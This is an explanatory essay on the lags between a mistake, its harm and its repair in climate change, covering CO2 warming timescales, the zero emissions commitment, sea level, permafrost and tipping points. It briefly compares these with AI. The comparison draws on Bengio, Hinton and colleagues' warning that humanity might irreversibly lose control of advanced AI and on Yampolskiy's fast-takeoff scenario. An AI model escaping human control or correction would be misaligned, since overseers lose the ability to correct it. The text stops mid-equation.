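# Delays in climate change and AI, and the time left to reverse mistakes

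## The delays between a mistake, its harm and its repair

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth, caused mainly by carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work, such as writing or programming, that otherwise takes human thought, and the most advanced systems increasingly act on their own. In both cases, a society can live with many mistakes if it notices and undoes them. Whether it succeeds depends on several delays and on how long the damage stays repairable.

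Suppose a householder lays a patio in August, and its slope sends rainwater towards an old apple tree. Two months later, autumn rain waterlogs the soil and the first roots die. Those two months are the *harm lag*, the time from an action to the first harm it causes. The tree looks healthy all winter. Eight months after the first roots died, a neighbour sees yellow leaves and traces them to the patio. Those eight months are the *detection lag*, the time from the first harm to someone recognising it and its cause. If the neighbour had blamed greenfly, the detection lag would have continued. Finding a contractor and digging a drain takes another month. This is the *response lag*, the time from recognition to a corrective measure being in force. The soil then takes a month to dry, and roots keep dying in the meantime. That month is the *settling lag*, the time from the corrective measure to the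 moment the system stops moving towards greater damage.

The whole process takes twelve months, and whether that is quick enough depends on the tree. The *point of no return* is the moment after which no available measure can prevent or undo the damage on a timescale that matters to those affected. The tree reaches it when it has lost so many roots that it will die whatever anyone does. A sapling planted in the same spot would need decades to reach the same size, which is too long for the householder, though a forester planning for the next century might call it a repair. The *correction window* is the time from the action, here the laying of the patio, to the point of no return. If the window is eighteen months, the drain saves the tree, but if it is only nine, the tree is past saving a month before the neighbour looks up.

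### Stocks, flows and inertia

The soil around the tree stays wet because water arrives faster than it drains. An amount that builds up in this way is a *stock*, and whatever enters or leaves it over time is a *flow*. John Sterman, who directs the System Dynamics Group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, explains the climate with a bathtub into which someone pours water twice as fast as it drains, as MIT News reports. The arithmetic is simple:

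change in the stock = (inflow − outflow) × time

If the tub holds 150 litres and already contains 90, and the tap adds 10 litres a minute while the drain removes 5, the water rises by 5 litres a minute and overflows after 12 minutes. Cutting the inflow by 30 per cent, to 7 litres a minute, only delays the overflow to 30 minutes, because the water still rises by 2 litres a minute. The level falls only if the inflow drops below 5 litres a minute. For carbon dioxide, the tap is emissions, the water is the amount in the air, and the drain is what oceans and plants take up. In experiments with the educator Linda Booth Sweeney, Sterman found that even highly educated people underestimate how far emissions have to fall. This error matters for policy because people who think climate change is easy to reverse may prefer to wait and see.

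The amount of a gas in the air depends as much on how fast it is removed as on how fast it is emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, contrasts two gases in *Climate Change 2001* (2001). If methane emissions hold steady, the amount of methane in the air levels off within decades, whereas natural processes return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level only over geological time. Flaws in software also accumulate. Each faulty piece of code that a programmer accepts from an AI assistant adds to the flaws in use, and each repair removes one. As long as new faults outnumber repairs, a more careful assistant slows the growth of the total but doesn't shrink it.

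A system with a large stock and small flows has *inertia*, the tendency to keep its state or course for some time after the forces acting on it change. The IPCC used the word in much the same sense, to mean a delay, slowness or resistance in the response of "climate, biological, or human systems", including change that continues after its cause has gone. Human systems such as a parliament or a power industry can be as slow to respond as an ocean.

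Inertia and irreversibility are different properties, so the speed of a change doesn't show whether it can be reversed. A stone cellar has a lot of inertia, taking weeks to warm in summer and weeks to cool in autumn, but it returns to the same temperatures every year. A password posted in public is known to strangers within minutes, and nothing done later can make it secret again.

The IPCC formally defines a changed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery from it takes significantly longer than the change itself took. The World (2014), a news outlet, quoted this definition when a draft UN climate report leaked. The definition considers only natural recovery, whereas the point of no return, as defined above, also takes human help into account. A lake that nature would need centuries to clean has not passed that point if engineers can clean it in ten years. *The concepts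 of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a review of the scientific literature, found that 74.7 per cent of the articles it analysed that make substantive use of these terms do not explicitly define them. Some uses mean a permanent change, others only a change that lasts long on the scale of interest.

Earlier research had found that the warming already caused by past carbon dioxide emissions is irreversible for at least 1,000 years. *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* (Matthews and Solomon, 2013) explains that this does not make further warming unavoidable. Some people had confused these terms and concluded that temperatures must keep rising whatever anyone does. *Committed change*, which will still happen after its cause has stopped, is a separate quantity that physicists have to work out for each part of the climate. In the terms used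 here, the window for preventing future emissions is still open, even though the window for undoing old ones may have closed.

### A rule for counting the time

The definitions combine into a simple rule. People can correct a mistake if

harm lag + detection lag + response lag + settling lag < correction window

The rule is a way of keeping track of time devised for this comparison, not a finding from climate science or AI research, and it adds no facts. It works only if the window closes when the damage becomes permanent. The last day on which digging a drain would have saved the apple tree already allows for the month the soil takes to dry, so treating that day as the end of the window would count the month twice.

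Three invented cases illustrate the sum. In the slow case, a factory's waste seeps towards an underground lake that will be impossible to clean after 200 years. The waste reaches the first well after 10 years, chemists need another 20 to identify the source, a ban takes 40 more, and waste already in the soil keeps arriving for a further 30. In the fast but visible case, a faulty update begins deleting a company's records after one day, and the company overwrites its backups after 30 days. Staff recognise the fault nine days after the first deletion, withdraw the update two days later, and wait one more day for the last machines to stop. In the hidden case, sensors that nobody can retrieve from the sea floor accept new software only for the first 30 days, and a flaw in them will shut them down on day 60.

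| Invented case | Correction window | Harm lag | Detection lag | Response lag | Settling lag | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 200 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| Fast but visible | 30 days | 1 day | 9 days | 2 days | 1 day | 17 days |
| Hidden | 30 days | 60 days | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | none |

In one way, the fast case is safer than the slow one. Its lags take up 13 of 30 days, or 43 per cent of the window, while those in the slow case take up half. If every lag doubled, the company would still finish on day 26, but the slow case would use up all 200 years and fail the test. This advantage depends on a response lag of two days. If a committee took 20 days to decide to withdraw the update, the lags would total 31 days and the records would be gone. An extra 18 days would make no difference to the underground lake.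 Short windows are therefore dangerous mainly where some human step takes a fixed amount of time, however urgent the matter is.

In the hidden case, the first harm, a sensor failure, comes a month after the window has closed, so even an immediate response is too late. Staff can repair the flaw in time only if they find it before it causes any harm, which counts as a negative detection lag. If a test exposes the flaw on day 5, 55 days before the first harm, the time from action to recognition is 60 − 55 = 5 days, and 25 days remain for the repair. AI systems can also carry defects of this kind, called *latent flaws*, which are present in a deployed system but have not yet shown themselves.

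Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Nobody knows the length of most correction windows in advance, and the IPCC warned that the positions of climate thresholds may be poorly known. If the underground lake's window might be anything from 80 to 200 years, a response that takes 100 years may or may not be in time, and the people responsible could find out only by trying it. The starting date can also be unclear. A factory's waste comes from roughly one decision, but global emissions come from billions of decisions, each with its own starting date.

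The lags also affect one another. The social theorist David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling new technology, which *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, sums up as too little knowledge early and too little control late. People and institutions organize themselves around a technology while its effects are still unclear. By the time those effects are plain, groups with an interest in keeping the technology obstruct efforts to control it. In terms of the rule, a long detection lag lengthens the response lag that follows, so the two cannot simply be estimated separately and added. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, pointed out that keeping a technology easy to correct brings high control costs, which depend on the cost of monitoring, the cost of errors and the time needed to correct them.

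### Why slowness is not the same as safety

Inertia delays the damage from a mistake, but it also delays the warning and the effect of the remedy. A system that responds slowly therefore does not necessarily leave more time to reverse the mistake, even though it takes longer to reach disaster.

If the ground in the underground lake example were denser, everything in it would move more slowly. The window might grow from 200 to 250 years, but the harm lag might also grow by 20 years and the settling lag by 30. The lags would then add up to 30 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 150 years, leaving 100 years to spare, the same as before. The politics would be harder, because recognition would come in year 50 instead of year 30, and the people who finally pay for the ban would see no improvement for 60 years. If the settling lag grew by 40 years instead of 30, the time to spare would fall to 90 years, making the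 slower system more dangerous than the original.

The IPCC similarly noted that its emissions scenarios differ little at first but lead to large differences in the climate of 2100. Actual emissions in the early years would therefore hardly show which path the world was on.

### Comparing AI with the climate

Researchers who worry about AI have used the slowness of climate change as both a warning and a contrast. The best-known statement is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short consensus paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) in the journal Science. Climate change took decades to be acknowledged and confronted, they wrote, and "for AI, decades could be too long". Those decades include both the detection lag and the response lag, so the concern is that similar human delays could outlast a shorter window for reversing mistakes. They gave no figure for that window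 and granted that nobody knows for certain how AI will develop. They judged that it could be short because they took seriously the possibility that systems outperforming people across many critical fields would arrive within the current decade or the next, and they thought humanity might then irreversibly lose control of them.

Several of their proposals would shorten particular lags. Compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would reveal problems sooner. Rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities would allow much of the decision-making to happen before an emergency. They also wanted developers to identify the risks of the next generation of systems in advance, which is the negative detection lag of the hidden case. They acknowledged how hard this is, since tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule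 one out.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compared the speed of climate change with that of an AI "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a definition in which a slow takeoff takes years and a fast one takes months or even minutes. Yampolskiy likened climate change, with its few degrees over 100 years, to a slow (or "soft") takeoff. A fast takeoff would be like a rise of 100 degrees in a week. If "a few degrees" means three, that rise is about 170,000 times as fast as climate change.

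Yampolskiy's comparison is an illustration, and it understates how much slower climate change is than the AI scenario. Even a slow takeoff lasts only years, while the warming he describes lasts a century. More importantly, the rate of change does not determine any of the lags. A sudden and obvious failure may leave more room for correction than a gradual one that nobody recognises, as the deleted records and the underground lake suggest. Yampolskiy used the comparison to argue that AI risk may be less forgiving than climate risk. That follows if faster AI leaves less time to correct mistakes while the human lags stay the same.

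Climate change has no single delay between an emission and its harm, because the air responds within years and the deep ocean over centuries. Ricke and Caldeira's *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after carbon dioxide emission* (2014) puts the median time from an emission to its greatest warming at 10.1 years. Citing this result, IOP Publishing's *CO2 warming effects felt just a decade after being emitted* (2014) describes the belief that the harm takes several decades to arrive as a common misconception. Other effects do play out over longer periods. The warming from a single emission can last more than a century, and the IPCC expected the sea to keep rising for many centuries after greenhouse gas concentrations had levelled off.

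## How soon carbon dioxide warms the planet, and what happens when emissions stop

Emissions add carbon dioxide to the air, where it traps heat that warms the Earth's surface. Most of the delay comes after the gas traps the heat, because the ocean absorbs so much of it before the surface warms. Meanwhile, oceans and plants keep removing carbon dioxide from the air, which limits the warming. The balance between these two processes determines the harm lag of an emission and whether warming continues after emissions stop.

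### From emission to trapped heat

Every 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon that people burn adds one part per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide to the air. Oceans and plants then take some of it back, quickly at first and later very slowly. Climate scientists describe the share of a one-off emission that is still in the air after t years with a formula of this kind:

share left = f∞ + f₁e^(−t/τ₁) + f₂e^(−t/τ₂) + f₃e^(−t/τ₃)

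The last three terms behave like bathtubs that drain at different speeds. Each τ is a *time constant*, the time a tub needs to lose about 63 per cent of its contents. *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment into thermal warming pipeline and carbon*, a preprint by Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026), gives typical values of 3 to 15 years for the fastest drain, which is mainly the surface ocean, and 100 to 400 years for the slowest, the deep ocean. The remaining term, f∞, is the 15 to 30 per cent of the carbon dioxide that never drains in their model.

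The heat that the extra gas traps is its *radiative forcing*, F, measured in watts per square metre. It follows a logarithm:

F = 5.35 × ln(concentration / 284.3 ppm)

Doubling the pre-industrial concentration of 284.3 ppm therefore gives a forcing of 3.71 watts per square metre. Because of the logarithm, each additional ppm traps a little less heat than the one before. Emitting 100 billion tonnes of carbon adds 47 ppm, which would have trapped 0.82 watts per square metre in pre-industrial air but only 0.61 in the air of 2010, which already held 389 ppm. The gas starts trapping heat as soon as it is in the air, so this step adds almost nothing to the harm lag.

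### Two layers of ocean

The simplest useful model of the delay has two boxes. The upper box combines the air, the land and the top layer of the ocean, and the lower box is the deep ocean. If T is the warming of the upper box and D the warming of the lower one, then

C₁ × dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − D)

C₂ × dD/dt = γ(T − D)

C₁ and C₂ are heat capacities, the amounts of heat needed to warm each box by one degree. The feedback λ measures how much more heat the planet radiates to space for each degree of surface warming, and γ measures how easily heat passes between the boxes. The surface gains heat from the forcing and loses it to space and the deep ocean.

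Ricke and Caldeira list the values with which these equations best imitate MPI-ESM-LR, a full-scale climate model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. The feedback is 1.12 and the exchange 0.790 watts per square metre per degree. The heat capacities are 187 million joules per square metre per degree for the upper box and 2,220 million for the lower. Since the deep ocean holds so much more heat than the surface, the system has two very different time constants, for which Sanderson and colleagues give approximate formulas:

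fast: C₁/(λ + γ) = 187 million/1.91 ≈ 98 million seconds ≈ 3 years

slow: (C₂/γ) × (λ + γ)/λ = (2,220 million/0.790) × (1.91/1.12) ≈ 4.8 billion seconds ≈ 150 years

If the carbon dioxide concentration doubled overnight and stayed there, the surface would warm by 3.71/1.91 = 1.9 °C within about ten years. Warming would then slow sharply because the deep ocean would still be cold and would keep absorbing heat from the surface. As the deep ocean warmed, it would absorb less, and total surface warming would rise slowly to 2.6 °C after a century and eventually to 3.71/1.12 = 3.3 °C. Nearly 60 per cent of the warming would therefore occur within about a decade, and the rest would take centuries.

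Full-scale models behave in roughly this way. *Projections of the pace of warming following an abrupt increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration* (Caldeira and Myhrvold, 2013) compared how 20 of them responded to a sudden quadrupling of the gas. The median model completed 54 per cent of its eventual warming in ten years and 71 per cent in a hundred. But the models differed widely in absolute terms. Four warmed by 4 °C within the first decade, while three took more than a century to warm that much.

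The two time constants are convenient but may not correspond to two distinct processes. Caldeira and Myhrvold found that a model ocean with no separate layers, where heat spreads downwards, predicted the effects of a gradual rise in carbon dioxide about as well as two time constants did. Adding a third time constant gave the best fit to the sudden quadrupling. In that fit, a median of 23 per cent of the warming arrived on a timescale of about eight months, probably because land heats up quickly. Sanderson and colleagues note that models run to equilibrium take closer to a thousand years to settle, so the 150 years for MPI-ESM-LR is a working figure for the next century or two.

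### The warming from a single emission

In reality, the concentration does not stay where an emission puts it. Ricke and Caldeira therefore combined the decline of the gas with the response of the temperature:

warming after t years = α × ∫ A(s) × R′(t − s) ds, for s from 0 to t

Here A(s) is the share of the emission still in the air after s years, R′ is the rate at which the surface warms at a given time after a sudden step in concentration, and α scales the result. This formula, called a *convolution*, treats the emission as one large step up in concentration, followed by many small steps down as oceans and plants absorb the gas. Each step causes a delayed change in temperature, and the formula adds these changes together.

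The median time to peak warming is 10.1 years, calculated from 6,000 combinations of 15 models of the carbon cycle, 20 estimates of how strongly the climate eventually warms and 20 estimates of how much the ocean slows that warming. In 90 per cent of the combinations, the peak comes between 6.6 and 30.7 years after the emission. Each billion tonnes of carbon adds about 2.2 thousandths of a degree at the peak, and a median of 82 per cent of that warming remains a century after the emission.

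The table compares this with a concentration that stays elevated. The middle column comes from the formula that Ricke and Caldeira fitted to their median case, and the last column comes from the two-box equations with the values for MPI-ESM-LR.

| Years afterwards | One-off emission: share of its peak warming | Concentration raised and held: share of its final warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 16% |
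| 5 | 93% | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 57% |
| 50 | 86% | 69% |
| 100 | 82% | 77% |

The ocean responds equally slowly in both columns. Warming from the one-off emission peaks early because carbon dioxide in the air is already declining by the time the deep ocean begins to warm, so the later part of the warming never happens. A harm lag of about ten years therefore depends as much on the carbon sinks as on the ocean's heat capacity.

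The method treats the uptake of carbon and of heat as independent, although an ocean that mixes quickly probably absorbs more of both. All the models could also share the same error. In 119 of the 6,000 combinations, the temperature was still rising after a hundred years. The result is a global average, and Ricke and Caldeira expected the peak to come later at high latitudes.

They had also tested only a modest emission of 100 billion tonnes of carbon. Zickfeld and Herrington (2015), in *The time lag between a carbon dioxide emission and maximum warming increases*, tested larger ones in the University of Victoria's climate model. For 100 billion tonnes, the greatest warming of the first century came after 11 years, in line with the earlier result. The lag was 31 years for 1,000 billion tonnes and 785 years for 5,000 billion. A larger emission takes longer to leave the air, and its forcing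 falls more slowly still because forcing depends on the logarithm of the concentration. The ocean's uptake of heat also weakens more slowly, which delays the surface warming further. A tonne of carbon therefore has a longer lag if people emit it later, when more has already accumulated.

The date of the peak can still mislead people about how long the harm takes to arrive. With 1,000 billion tonnes, the model reached 93 per cent of its peak warming within ten years, and the last 7 per cent took another 21 years. When a temperature curve is almost flat, a slight change in the balance between carbon and heat can move its peak by decades while hardly changing the temperature people experience.

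### Constant concentrations and zero emissions

Carbon Brief's *Will global warming ‘stop’ as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?* attributes much of the confusion about future warming to mixing up two scenarios, one in which the concentration of carbon dioxide stays at its present level and another in which emissions fall to zero and the concentration begins to drop. Keeping the concentration constant would require further emissions to replace the carbon dioxide that oceans and plants remove.

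The two-box equations give the warming still to come once the carbon dioxide concentration stops rising. If the forcing rises steadily over 100 years to 3.1 watts per square metre, MPI-ESM-LR's values give a warming of 1.8 °C by the end. If the concentration then stays fixed, the temperature eventually reaches 3.1/1.12 = 2.8 °C. The committed warming is therefore 0.9 °C, and about 0.3 °C of it arrives in the first 50 years.

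With zero emissions, the forcing itself begins to fall. Williams, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment*, analysed nine full-scale models in which emissions stop abruptly after a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. On average, 52 per cent of that carbon was in the air when emissions stopped, 38 per cent was there 50 years later, and 34 per cent after 90 years. The effect on temperature follows from a simple balance:

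forcing = heat radiated to space + heat absorbed by the planet, mostly the ocean

When emissions stopped, the forcing averaged 3.1 watts per square metre. The planet was radiating 2.0 of this to space as extra heat, and the ocean was absorbing the other 1.1. Some 70 to 90 years later, the forcing averaged 2.4, with 1.9 radiated to space and 0.5 absorbed by the ocean. The forcing had fallen by 0.7, but the ocean was absorbing 0.6 less, so the heat radiated to space had hardly changed. Since that heat depends on the surface temperature, the temperature had hardly changed either.

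Sanderson and colleagues separated the two effects in ten models in which emissions ran at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century and then stopped. Fifty years after emissions stopped, the unfinished warming of the ocean had added 0.22 °C, and the continued uptake of carbon had removed 0.23 °C. They describe the near-equality as a physical coincidence. With a slightly weaker carbon sink or a more sensitive climate, the planet would warm further after emissions stopped.

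### Estimates of the zero emissions commitment

The *zero emissions commitment* (ZEC) is the change in global temperature after carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. In the nine models that Williams and colleagues studied, the ZEC after 50 years averaged −0.11 °C and ranged from −0.3 °C (cooling) to 0.28 °C (warming). On average, 93 per cent of the warming present when emissions stopped remained 50 years later.

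Nine models are too few to cover all the possibilities, so Williams and colleagues also ran a simpler model 10 million times with different settings and kept the 1,138 versions that matched climate observations. The median change after 50 years was almost the same, at −0.10 °C, but the range containing 90 per cent of the versions was wider, from −0.47 to 0.43 °C. After 100 years, that range was −0.56 to 0.82 °C. The best single estimate is therefore that the temperature stays roughly level, but the uncertainty grows with time and extends further towards warming than towards cooling.

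Differences in how the nine models handle heat explain 58 per cent of the variation in their ZEC, and differences in their carbon sinks explain 40 per cent. Three of the models leave out the nutrients that limit plant growth, so their forests may absorb more carbon than real soils could support. Correcting this would raise the ZEC.

Natural ups and downs in the climate also make a change of a tenth of a degree hard to measure. Williams and colleagues averaged temperatures over 20 years to reduce this problem. *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions* (Borowiak, King and colleagues, 2025) calculates the temperature change after emissions stop abruptly, using a method that filters out natural variation on several timescales.

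An abrupt stop is convenient to simulate, but real emissions would decline over decades. Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in a gradual decline, much of the zero emissions commitment (ZEC) appears before emissions reach zero. The oceans and plants have more time to adjust during the decline, so less of the adjustment happens afterwards.

### The dispute over warming "in the pipeline"

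In 2023 the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues argued that a good deal of warming is still "in the pipeline". The Earth now absorbs more heat than it radiates. According to Sanderson and colleagues' summary, Hansen's group estimated that this energy imbalance would warm the planet by several tenths of a degree more if the composition of the air stayed the same.

Their calculation also used a two-box model, with an extra factor for where warming occurs. While the deep ocean is absorbing heat, some regions warm less than they eventually will, and this pattern lets the planet radiate more heat than it will once the ocean has finished warming. Estimates of the climate's sensitivity based on recent decades may therefore be too low. Sanderson and colleagues cite two later findings that support this concern. Armour and colleagues (2024) showed that the observed pattern of sea temperatures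 may have made the climate look less sensitive than it is, and Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that models with a sensitivity above 2.5 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide best reproduce the growth of the planet's energy imbalance between 2001 and 2023.

Hansen's pipeline is consistent with a ZEC near zero because the pipeline assumes that the atmosphere's composition stays constant, while the ZEC assumes zero emissions. A larger pipeline should still raise the ZEC somewhat. Sanderson and colleagues calculated that if the share of the eventual warming that has already happened were 10 per cent lower than the models suggest, the warming to come at a constant composition would grow by about 0.5 °C, but the ZEC after 50 years would rise by only about 0.05 °C.

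This reply is good for the next 50 years but weaker for the centuries after that. The deep ocean has a slow time constant of about 150 years, so it delivers little more than a quarter of its remaining warming in the first 50. Whether people ever feel the rest depends on how much carbon the sinks remove in the meantime. Sanderson and colleagues concede that a simulation covering 100 years after emissions stop is too short to distinguish carbon that leaves the air slowly from carbon that never leaves.

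The level of warming at which emissions stop also matters. Oceans and soils absorb carbon 1 to 6 per cent less efficiently for each degree of warming, in Sanderson and colleagues' typical range. In Zickfeld and Herrington's largest case, 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon are emitted at once and nothing afterwards. The temperature does not peak for 785 years, so the ZEC is positive for most of a millennium. This case is extreme, since emitting that much carbon would take 500 years at 10 billion tonnes a year. But at 1,000 billion tonnes the ZEC is already positive in some of the nine models, including the British model UKESM1. Palazzo Corner and colleagues (2023), in *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization*, warn that climate policy overlooks the possibility of significant warming after net zero.

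### Aerosols and other greenhouse gases

The ZEC covers only carbon dioxide, but burning coal and oil also releases sulphur, which forms tiny reflective particles called *aerosols* that cool the planet. If people stopped burning fossil fuels, rain would wash these particles out of the air within weeks. Their cooling effect would disappear, and the surface would warm with its fast time constant of a few years. If, for illustration, the loss of aerosols added 0.5 watts per square metre, the values for MPI-ESM-LR would give a warming of 0.5/1.91 ≈ 0.26 °C within about a decade. This is more than twice the average cooling in the nine-model ZEC.

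Methane, by contrast, warms the planet, and its concentration falls within decades of a cut in emissions. The temperature after emissions of all kinds stop depends on how quickly each of these substances declines, so a small ZEC doesn't rule out a temporary rise.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for a balance between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in general, not only carbon dioxide (Allen, *Net Zero*, 2022). In *Multi-century cooling after net-zero greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), Nathaniel Tarshish of Harvard University and co-authors estimate that if the world achieved this balance, the temperature would fall by at least 0.6 °C over the following centuries.

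This does not conflict with a ZEC near zero either, because net zero for all greenhouse gases is a stricter goal than net zero for carbon dioxide alone. Farming, for example, will probably go on releasing some methane and nitrous oxide. To balance those emissions, people would have to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they put in. The amount of methane in the air then stays roughly level while carbon dioxide keeps falling, so the total forcing falls. *Less than net zero needed to stabilize climate*, a summary of the research in the same journal, notes that the cooling is strongest in this case.

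It is still unclear how certain the cooling is. An earlier abstract by Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung (2025), *Cooling after net zero*, traced the disagreement between models to two quantities, one governing how far the carbon cycle is from balance and the other how far the ocean is. After narrowing both with several lines of evidence, it estimates a more than 95 per cent chance that temperatures will decline, with a median fall of 40 per cent in the warming since pre-industrial times. Williams and colleagues' simpler model gives a much less certain result for carbon dioxide alone. Four centuries after emissions stop, its 90 per cent range runs from 0.46 °C of cooling to 1.02 °C of warming. The two results cover different gases, but the gap between them also depends on whether Tarshish and his co-authors narrowed the two quantities correctly.

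Even if they have, the cooling would come too slowly to help most people now alive. The cooling also requires the world to reach net zero and stay there for centuries. The sea would keep rising even as the air cooled, according to the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026).

### What remains of the "decades of delay"

Well-informed people have believed in a long delay. Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, said the damage done today "will not be seen for at least 50 years". Caldeira himself had earlier said the climate takes several decades to respond fully to a cut in emissions, as he and Ricke acknowledge in their paper.

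Most of the surface warming from a carbon dioxide emission occurs within five years, so people who avoid an emission today benefit well within their own lifetimes. The claim of a long delay is therefore wrong for surface temperature in the form that matters most to policy. The settling lag for temperature is also short. The best estimate is that once carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, carbon dioxide stops raising the temperature almost at once, give or take a few tenths of a degree over the next 50 years. The old figure of several decades applies if concentrations are held constant, which nobody now proposes as a goal.

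The claim still holds for damage that builds up over time. Ricke and Caldeira point out that ecosystems suffer from many warm years in a row and that ice sheets can go on melting for thousands of years, so the greatest damage may come long after the greatest warming. They therefore acknowledge that Chu's 50 years may well be accurate.

Ricke and Caldeira suggest that the main delays in limiting climate change may be the time needed to reach political agreement and to replace the energy system. These delays matter so much because stopping emissions halts warming but doesn't reverse it. If emissions continue at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, every ten-year delay in reaching zero adds about 0.2 °C of warming, roughly four-fifths of which would remain a century later. Halting AI development would likewise prevent further changes without undoing those already made.

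## Slow climate damage, and how long a tipping threshold can be exceeded

Once carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, the surface temperature should stay roughly level, but ice sheets, the deep ocean and frozen ground will keep adjusting to past warming for centuries or millennia. Parts of the climate may also have a *tipping threshold*, a level of warming beyond which their own feedbacks push them into a different state. Crossing the threshold does not immediately make the change permanent, so the time left for reversal depends on how quickly each part responds.

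### Sea level after warming stops

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because melting ice on land adds water. Both processes are slow. Water that sinks in the North Atlantic stays below the surface for centuries, and water that sinks around Antarctica does so for millennia, so the deep ocean has not yet adjusted even to the warming of the last century.

*The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* gives approximate figures for the total rise per degree of surface warming. The last column applies them to warming that stays at 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels.

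| Time | Rise per degree of warming | Rise at 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.6 m | 0.9 m |
| 2,000 years | 4 m | 6 m |
| 10,000 years | 7 m | 10.5 m |

Expansion of seawater accounts for only about 0.25 metres of the 4 metres of sea-level rise per degree of warming after 2,000 years, and nearly all the rest comes from melted ice. Less than a tenth of the 10,000-year rise happens in the first century, so the damage people see in a lifetime is a poor guide to the damage they have caused. Evidence from the last warm period between ice ages supports the scale of these figures, since temperatures were then 0.5 to 1.5 °C higher and the sea was 5 to 10 metres higher.

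Cooling the planet again would reduce later sea level rise but not reverse the rise that had already happened. In 2024 the newspaper Dawn reported an estimate that the sea could rise an extra 40 centimetres if warming exceeded 1.5 °C for a century.

### Frozen ground and regional heat

*Permafrost*, ground that stays frozen all year, covers 20 to 25 per cent of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. It holds nearly twice as much carbon as the air, according to *Stabilizing time-lagged climate impacts requires net-negative emissions for centuries* (Bednar, Baklanov and colleagues, 2026). When the ground thaws, microbes break down the old plant matter in it and release carbon dioxide and methane. The decay continues as long as thawed material remains, and even a sudden fall in temperature would stop it only after a delay. Refreezing the ground would halt the decay but would not put the lost carbon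 back.

Permafrost will probably release much less carbon than it stores. In the median results of Bednar and colleagues, it accounts for about 5 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people would have to remove from the air to stabilise the sea and the permafrost. But in 2.4 per cent of the simulations of their least favourable scenario, permafrost releases more than 300 billion tonnes of carbon. Ricke and Caldeira calculated that each billion tonnes causes 0.0022 °C of warming, so 300 billion tonnes would add about 0.7 °C.

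Heat can also worsen in some places while the global average stays level. *Heatwaves in a net zero World* (Perkins-Kirkpatrick et al., 2025) simulated the 1,000 years after the world reaches net zero, with net-zero dates at five-year intervals from 2030 to 2060. According to SciTechDaily's summary, heatwaves were hotter, longer and more frequent the later net zero came, and they did not decline meaningfully over the millennium. In some regions they kept getting worse if net zero came in 2050 or later, partly because the Southern Ocean kept warming. With net zero that late, countries near the equator could expect a heatwave that breaks today's records at least once a year.

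The projected effect of reaching net zero early or late is probably more reliable than the projected details of the following thousand years. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* points out that simulations lasting several centuries differ greatly between models, and in some of them the surface cools for a century and then warms again. A different model might therefore show heatwaves easing over time. But people who build houses and hospitals cannot count on that, and Perkins-Kirkpatrick's co-author Andrew King expects adaptation to be "the work of centuries, not decades".

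### A ball in a hollow

Sea level and permafrost respond gradually, but a system with a tipping threshold can change course abruptly. Such a system, for example an ice sheet or an ocean current, is like a ball in a hollow on a hillside. The ball's position represents the system's state, and the hollow represents its present, stable condition. A low rim separates the hollow from a long slope down to a different state. A hot year or a storm may push the ball a little way up the side, but it rolls back. Warming makes the hollow shallower and brings its lowest point closer to the rim. At the threshold the two meet, and the hollow disappears.

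The simplest equation that behaves in this way describes what mathematicians call a *fold*:

dx/dt = p + x²

Here x is the position of the ball, and p is how far the warming is beyond the threshold, so p is negative below the threshold. The x² represents a feedback that speeds up the change once it is under way. If p is −1, the ball can rest at the bottom of the hollow, at x = −1, and the rim is at x = +1. If p rises to −0.25, the bottom and the rim move to −0.5 and +0.5, and the rim is an eighth as high as before. A disturbance that was once harmless may now push the ball over the rim, even though the warming hasn't reached the threshold.

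Above the threshold, p is positive and the ball can only roll downhill, slowly at first because the ground is almost flat where the hollow used to be. With p at 0.01, the ball needs about π/√0.01 = 31 units of time to cross this stretch. If the warming falls below the threshold before then, a hollow and a rim form again. The ball rolls back into the hollow if the rim forms ahead of it or overtakes it as the cooling continues. Otherwise it keeps rolling towards the other state.

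The threshold is therefore the level of warming at which the hollow disappears. The point of no return comes later, when no cooling that people could achieve would restore the rim in front of the ball. The time between the two is part of the correction window, but people cannot identify it from temperature readings alone.

### Why the way back can be longer

After a system has tipped, cooling to just below the threshold may not restore it, because the new state is also stable. The original state then returns only at a lower level of warming, if at all. This difference between the warming level at which a system tips and the level at which it recovers is called *hysteresis*.

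A model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) makes the difference easy to calculate. The AMOC carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt in the northern water, making it lighter and less likely to sink. In Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, the model has a single equation:

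dy/dt = F − y × [1 + 6.2 × (1 − y)²]

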